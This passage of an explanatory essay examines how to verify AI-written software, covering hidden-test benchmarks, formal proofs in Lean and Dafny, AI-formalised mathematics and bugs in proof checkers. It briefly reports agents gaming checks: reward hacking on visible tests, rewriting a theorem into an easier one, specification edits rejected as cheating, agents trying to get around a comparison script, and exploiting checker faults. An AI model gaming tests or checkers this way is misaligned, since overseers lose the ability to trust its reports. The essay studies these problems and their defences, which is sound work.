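*SpecBench* (2026) measures how much visible tests can overstate an agent's success. It gives agents a specification and visible tests that check each feature separately, then runs hidden tests that combine the features as a real user would. All the leading agents passed essentially all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones, and the gap grew by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the amount of code. Visible tests are therefore least reliable for the largest programs, which are also the hardest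 for people to read.

SpecBench treats the gap between visible and hidden test results as a measure of reward hacking, which may be too harsh. *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones isn't proof of cheating. An agent may have tried honestly and failed to see how two features affect each other. A team shouldn't release the code in either case, but an honest mistake calls for a better specification or a stronger model, while cheating is also a reason to distrust the agent's other work.

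Hidden tests can only sample what the software does. Suppose a program fails on 1% of customer requests. It still has a 37% chance of passing 100 hidden tests drawn at random from such requests, and a 5% chance of passing 300. A team would need about 30,000 tests without a failure to be similarly confident that the program fails on less than one request in 10,000. The tests would also have to resemble real use, and the customers of a new product may do things nobody predicted.

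A hidden test can also be wrong. Correct code then fails, the agent can't see why, and its team may spend hours looking for a fault in it. If a team keeps sending rejected code back until it passes, some bad versions will get through by luck. The team can reduce this problem by keeping a final set of tests that it runs only once, just before release.

### What tests leave unchecked

A test suite runs the program, so it can't easily show whether anyone will be able to change the code later. Carlini considers the compiler's code reasonable but far below what an expert would write. New features broke old ones, which suggests that how easily code can be changed matters in practice, even when agents make the changes. Automatic rules like OpenAI's can enforce names, file sizes and layers, but it is harder to write a rule that checks whether the layers are well chosen.

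Code can compile to an exact match of the original program and still be hard to read. According to Tom's Hardware's *Game decompilation hub freezes leaderboard*, many source texts compile to the same machine code, and unsupervised agents may find one no human developer would have written. Partly for this reason, the founder of decomp.dev, a website that tracked efforts to rebuild old games, closed its public index and leaderboard in October 2026. Hobbyists had rebuilt games mainly to understand how they worked, according to GamesRadar+'s *The community aspect of decompilation has been broken*, and the founder thought AI had turned this into "a hollow numbers game".

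Security is difficult to test because attackers look for inputs that the developers didn't consider. A test can confirm that customers see their own orders when they log in. To show by testing that nobody can ever see another customer's orders, a team would have to try every possible request, so some programmers want a mathematical proof instead. Testing with random inputs and using AI agents to search for weaknesses will find some of the flaws. Carlini, whose job was once to break into software to test its security, worries that programmers might release software they have never personally verified.

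Tests also can't show whether a team has built a product that people want. Agents could build a shop that passes every scenario but still confuses customers or is of no use to them. At OpenAI, engineers still decide what to build next and turn users' comments into new requirements for the agents. They can do this because several hundred colleagues use the product and complain about it. If agents make it practical for a team to build ten products at once, the team would need ten such groups of users and somebody with the time to listen to them.

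## Software with a machine-checked proof

In formal verification, someone writes a specification of exactly what a program must do, and a computer checks a proof that the code meets it. The proof can cover every possible input because it is based on what the code means, not on a sample of runs. A reviewer who trusts the check can skip both the code and the proof, however long they are. But the reviewer still has to read the specification and know the proof's assumptions, so verification reduces the work of reading only if these are easier to read than the code.

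### How a proof covers every input

Suppose the online shop needs to sort lists of prices from lowest to highest. There are about 10^96 possible lists of ten 32-bit numbers, so no computer could test them all. One simple program starts with an empty list and inserts the prices one at a time, putting each just before the first higher price, or at the end if there isn't one. A proof that the result is always in order has three steps:

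- An empty list is in order.
- If a list is in order, inserting a price this way keeps it in order, because everything before the new price is no higher and everything after it is higher.
- So the list is in order after one insertion, therefore after two, and so on for any number.

The middle step is a single argument that holds for any list and any price. Mathematicians call this method induction.

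Programmers write such arguments in a proof assistant, such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq (formerly Coq). Lean has a small core program, the kernel, that checks every step. Such a kernel needs only a few thousand lines, according to *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* by Leonardo de Moura (2026), Lean's chief architect. Dafny, and Verus for the language Rust, rely more on an automatic solver, and the programmer adds hints where the solver gets stuck. With either approach, nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof. If an AI agent makes up a step, the checker rejects it and the agent must try again.

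### A sorting program that returns nothing

Suppose the team's whole specification is "the output is in order". A program that ignores the prices and always returns an empty list would be useless, but it would have a short, valid proof that it meets the specification, because an empty list has nothing out of order.

Adding "the output contains exactly the items of the input" rules out the empty list, but the team can still get the formal version wrong. If it requires only that the same prices appear in both lists, a program could turn 5, 3, 3 into 3, 5 and lose an item. A correct specification has to count them:

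- For any two positions in the output, the earlier price is no higher than the later one.
- Every price appears as many times in the output as in the input.

Only one list satisfies both lines for any given input, so a program that meets them can't return the wrong prices. But it can still be far too slow. A program could meet the specification by trying every arrangement until it finds one in order, which could take 77 years for 20 prices at a billion arrangements a second. And if the shop sorts whole orders by price, the specification doesn't determine which of two £50 orders comes first.

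The reviewer now reads two lines instead of a program. That is an improvement, but the checker can't catch a mistake in those two lines.

### What proofs cost before AI

The best-known verified program is seL4, the core of an operating system. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, reports that as of 2009 it had 8,700 lines of C, and proving it correct had taken 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. That is 23 lines of proof and about half a working day for each line of code. At that rate, the ten engineers whose agents write 36,000 lines a week would need 3,600 colleagues to write the proofs.

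CompCert, a verified C compiler, is good evidence that proving software correct is worth the effort. In 2011 Yang and colleagues tested compilers with randomly generated programs. They found bugs in CompCert's unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation steps, according to *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. The C compiler that Carlini's agents wrote has been checked only by tests.

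Still, few companies adopted machine-checked proofs. Kleppmann, a computer scientist, explains that for most systems, bugs are expected to cost less than the proofs that would remove them. Users also bear much of the cost of bugs, which gives developers less reason to pay for proofs.

### Why two computer scientists expect proofs to become ordinary

Kleppmann predicts that AI will reverse this calculation, because agents make proofs much cheaper to write and also increase the need for them by producing more code than people can review. Proof writing suits language models unusually well, since the checker rejects any invalid proof they make up. Kleppmann expects that people will eventually not look at AI-written code at all, just as they don't look at a compiler's machine code. That comparison doesn't hold for requests in English, which are too ambiguous, though a formal specification at least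 has one exact meaning.

De Moura makes a similar case and adds that verified parts are easier to combine, because each part's proof can rely on the specifications of the others. He also thinks that certifying software for aircraft and medical devices, which now takes years, could take weeks. Where a specification is hard to write, he suggests using a slow program that is obviously correct instead. An agent then writes a fast version and proves that the two always give the same result.

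De Moura's project makes Lean, so he has a stake in the outcome. But Amazon's cloud business has already used Lean to verify Cedar, which controls who can access what, and Microsoft is using it to verify its cryptographic library SymCrypt.

### Two very large projects in mathematics

Both predictions depend on agents being able to write long proofs, and the clearest evidence that they can comes from mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, and in September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked version. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, dozens of Claude agents wrote it in 11 days, with occasional high-level instructions from one researcher. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

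At 300 lines an hour, one person would need more than 20 years of full-time work to read the proof. Nobody has to, because Lean checked the steps and another program confirmed that the theorem matched the statement in Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean. The proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

The agents failed at first because they lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that records which theorems depend on which, so agents can see what to prove next. In a second run, 1,000 agents finished in 28.7 hours with a proof one-seventh as long as the first, according to *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026). Anthropic helped them by supplying 59 intermediate statements to aim for and 47 smaller results from the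 first proof.

About 750 agents split the hardest part, which one agent had given less than a 1% chance of success, into 2,418 subtasks. Splitting work this finely is safer here than in ordinary programming, because the checker catches a faulty step before anyone relies on it.

The company Axiom Math has completed a project of similar size. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that the company's agents converted the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages on algebra, geometry and number theory, into roughly 16 million lines of Lean. The results build on one another, so the company wasn't sure at first that its agents could keep them all consistent. It gave the agents a loose structure, and they found their own tasks to work on in parallel. Axiom hopes that agents will eventually use this foundation to write verified software.

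### Why software is harder to state

Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, and mathematicians agreed on its meaning for centuries before anyone proved it. They had also worked out the route to a proof before Anthropic's result. Kevin Buzzard, who holds a five-year grant to formalise the theorem, says we learn nothing about mathematics from that result (The Next Web, *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*). It demonstrates how well agents can now turn a known argument into a machine-checked one.

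The shop has no agreed statement of its delivery rule. Before anyone can prove that the code follows the rule, somebody has to settle the cases it leaves open, such as discounts and returned goods. Writing a specification is useful because it forces people to notice such gaps, but it doesn't settle what customers would consider fair. De Moura acknowledges that a specification for a voting system or a medical device contains value judgements. Making the specification formal lets others inspect those judgements, but people still have to agree on them.

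Software also needs many more statements. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 43 projects based on real software, with 2,705 specifications, or about 63 per project. One specification, in a small banking example, requires a new account to have a balance of zero. The strongest agent's solutions had a median of 65 lines of code and 1,077 lines of proof. That is about 17 lines of proof per line of code, not far from seL4's 23, and roughly one specification per line of code. The banking specification takes four lines, so a reviewer could have more lines of specification to read than lines of code.

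This comparison is unfair to verification in some ways. It compares an average with a median, and the agents' Lean code was very compact. The original programs averaged about 2,900 lines, so the same number of specifications would come to one for every 46 lines. The researchers also wanted several specifications for each function, whereas a company might prove only the few properties it cares most about.

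The ten engineers can read 42% of what they and their agents write, so they could keep up by reading specifications instead of code if the specifications were less than 42% as long and no harder to read. Formal specifications are probably slower to read than code, at least for people who haven't learned the notation. But engineers don't have to reread a specification each time an agent rewrites the code that implements it.

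### How often agents succeed

Success rates vary enormously with how much of the work an agent has to do.

| Benchmark | What the agent must produce | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench | Missing hints for a Dafny program | about 89% |
| VERINA | A proof or refutation of a claim about a small program | 189 of 189 |
| AEGIS | A proof of a claim about translated Rust code | 1,054 of 2,000 (53%) |
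| Vero | The code and all the proofs for a whole project | 27 of 43 (63%) |
| VeriContest (LeetCode problems) | The specification, code and proof | 8% of attempts |

*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the DafnyBench record rose from about 68% in the original study. Success rates also depend on the tool. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), GPT-5 solved 76% of a set of 157 tasks in Dafny but only 31% in Verus.

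*Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) reports the VERINA and AEGIS results. The system uses Fable 5, an ordinary Anthropic model, which can send parts of a proof to other copies of itself. It solved nearly all the problems in the existing benchmarks, so the researchers built AEGIS from Rust programs translated into Lean. Real code has complications that mathematical functions don't. For example, adding 1 to the largest 32-bit number gives a result that doesn't fit in 32 bits, so a proof must show that the program never does this. The system had 30 minutes for each claim. Some claims were deliberately false, so even a perfect prover might not have reached 100%.

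GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, proved 87% of Vero's specifications but finished only 27 projects. Its failures were concentrated in the hardest projects, where many specifications depend on the same few facts that the agent never discovered. It would have finished almost no projects if the failures had been spread evenly. Claude Opus 4.8 finished 8 projects. The agents had 90 minutes, compared with 11 days for Fermat, though GPT-5.5 had finished 25 of its 27 projects after 45 minutes. Ye and colleagues published these results in August, and stronger models have come out since.

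AI can also prove results that experts have already proved. Iris is a large system, built in Rocq, for reasoning about programs that share memory or do several things at once. Kan and Kan (2026) report in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* that an agent using Claude Opus 4.7 proved all 4,257 lemmas (intermediate results) in Iris's four core modules, as well as 217 about parts of Rust's standard library. Choosing the lemmas is much of the difficulty, and experts had already done that. The model may also have seen the published proofs in training. However, the agent also proved 72 lemmas that nobody had yet carried over to the Lean version of Iris, so it can do more than repeat a proof word for word.

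The last row of the table is the closest to what a company without verification experts would want, which is to describe a program in English and get back a verified one. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) describes VCG, the system that achieved the 8%. The best result published before it was 5.5%, from GPT-5.5, though the two had different budgets and procedures.

### Proofs of the wrong thing

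A high success rate can also be weak evidence that programs are correct. Vempaty and colleagues reproduced an earlier system in which an AI writes a program in Dafny, which is then converted to Python. With Claude Opus 4.7, Dafny's verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. But 94.7% of the accepted programs included no formal claim about their results. For those programs, Dafny did check some useful properties, such as whether the program eventually stops, but not whether its answers were right.

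Only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a claim that referred to a separately defined specification. Claims written directly into the program can be just as meaningful, and including all of them raises the figure to 5.3%. Much of the reason it is so low is probably that the system gave the AI an example without any claim about the result. The main mistake is reporting "99.1% verified" as if it meant "99.1% correct".

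VCG requires every program to have a proof tied to a separate specification, but 11.5% of its verified programs failed hidden tests on one benchmark and 14.8% on another. A weak specification is a likely cause, though some of those tests may have been wrong, or the translation into Rust may have introduced a fault. Vempaty and colleagues give an example of a weak specification for a program that should return the largest number in a list. It requires only that the answer isn't negative, so a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 passes.

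An agent may change the statement it is supposed to prove, so De Moura's claim that "a proof cannot be gamed" is true only when the statement is fixed. Jones (2026) warns in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs* that models sometimes rewrite a problem into an easier one and prove that instead, without showing that the two are equivalent. Ganguly and colleagues guard against this by having a separate agent write each statement and locking it before the prover starts. On Vero, which also locks its specifications, the graders rejected 14% of GPT-5.5's unfinished specifications as attempts to cheat.

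Mistakes in a specification are much easier to find when it demands too much than when it demands too little. If no program can satisfy the specification, every attempt at a proof fails and somebody investigates. Vero lets agents submit a proof that a specification is impossible to satisfy, and this exposed several errors that the researchers had missed when reviewing by hand. When a specification demands too little, the proof gets easier and everything appears to work.

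One defence is to test the specification itself by giving it wrong answers and checking whether it rejects them. For example, an empty list as the output for 5, 3, 3 would expose the weak sorting specification. VeriContest includes a check of this kind. The method is similar to mutation testing and has the same limit, because somebody must think of the wrong answers that matter.

### A verified compression library

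The most closely examined AI-verified program so far is lean-zip, a Lean version of the widely used compression library zlib. Kim Morrison, a developer of Lean, had Claude write it with little guidance. The project took about 660 Claude Code sessions over two months, according to *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026). The main theorem about lean-zip is that compressing any data smaller than one gigabyte and then decompressing it returns exactly the original.

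The theorem is a strong guarantee against losing data, but it doesn't prove that files get smaller or that other programs can open them. A "compressor" that left every file unchanged would also satisfy it. Claude also ran zlib's existing tests on the new version, which covered different risks from the proof.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test in which a programmer removed the proofs and documentation and had an AI agent attack the code. The agent ran the program more than 105 million times on malformed input and found no memory faults in the verified code. Lean's design prevents many such faults even without proofs, so the proofs may not fully explain the result.

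The attack found two other bugs. One was in the part of the program that reads archives, about which nobody had proved anything. A 156-byte file labelled as containing several exabytes of data made the program run out of memory and crash. The other was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs, where a very large request for memory could produce a tiny allocation. The proofs had assumed that the runtime was correct.

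### When the checker is wrong

Even the checker can have faults. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. Lean accepted it because a fault in its kernel made it possible to prove a contradiction, and therefore any statement. Lean's developers released a fix one hour after receiving the report, according to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

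A week earlier, Lean (2026) had fixed another kernel fault, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. That fault didn't affect the recommended way of checking untrusted proofs. In September the security company Trail of Bits published a short, bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) traces it to a fault outside the kernel, in Lean's handling of text.

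A proof written in good faith is unlikely to trigger such a fault by accident. An agent that will try anything the checker accepts is more likely to find one. Heumann's agents, for example, tried to get around the script that compared their code with the game. The usual protection is to check a proof with several independently written kernels, since they probably won't all share a fault. Developers have written kernels in at least two languages besides that of the original, according to a June presentation by Lean. One of these kernels, nanoda, didn't have the fault behind the Collatz "disproof". But according to Lean, a single file could exploit both that fault and an unrelated one in nanoda.

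So far, people who looked at these false proofs could see the trick. In *Can You Hear the Shape of a Lean Soundness Bug?*, one party to a wager predicts that within a year a false proof will survive scrutiny by both people and AI. That would be harder to rule out in 13 million lines than in a very short proof. Even so, a kernel of a few thousand lines that many experts and agents try to break is much less code to trust than everything an agent writes.

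### Outside services, speed and change

A proof's guarantee also depends on its assumptions about everything outside the program. Suppose the shop proves that it charges each customer once, assuming that its payment provider ignores repeated requests. If the provider doesn't ignore them, some customers pay twice even though the proof is valid. Similarly, an attacker can sometimes work out a secret key from how long a calculation takes, and a proof can rule that out only if it describes the processor's timing accurately.

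Researchers can verify how several computers work together, even when some of them fail. De Moura describes a group that used a tool called Veil to verify a method for getting any number of machines to agree on a result. The group also found an inconsistency in an earlier verification of the same method. The main benchmarks largely leave out such systems. AEGIS excludes programs that keep information between requests, and Vero has few projects that do many things at once, though much business software does both.

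Agents may also give up speed to make a proof easier. Ye and colleagues found five cases in which an agent replaced an efficient method with a simpler, slower one that met the same specifications. The agents then proved all 250 specifications, compared with 201 when they had to keep the original method. De Moura's idea of proving a fast program equivalent to a slow one is a good answer if the team asks for the fast version. De Moura says Lean programs run about as fast as Haskell or OCaml programs, and he is still working on the gap for the most demanding code.

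Frequent changes are a bigger obstacle for ordinary companies. When the shop changes its delivery rule, somebody has to update the specification, and an edit in one place can break proofs elsewhere. Agents reduce the work of repairing proofs, but Vero measures only how well they build a project once and leaves maintenance for future work. De Moura would start with cryptography, compression, databases and the code that reads common file and message formats, because they have precise jobs that rarely change and many other programs depend on them.
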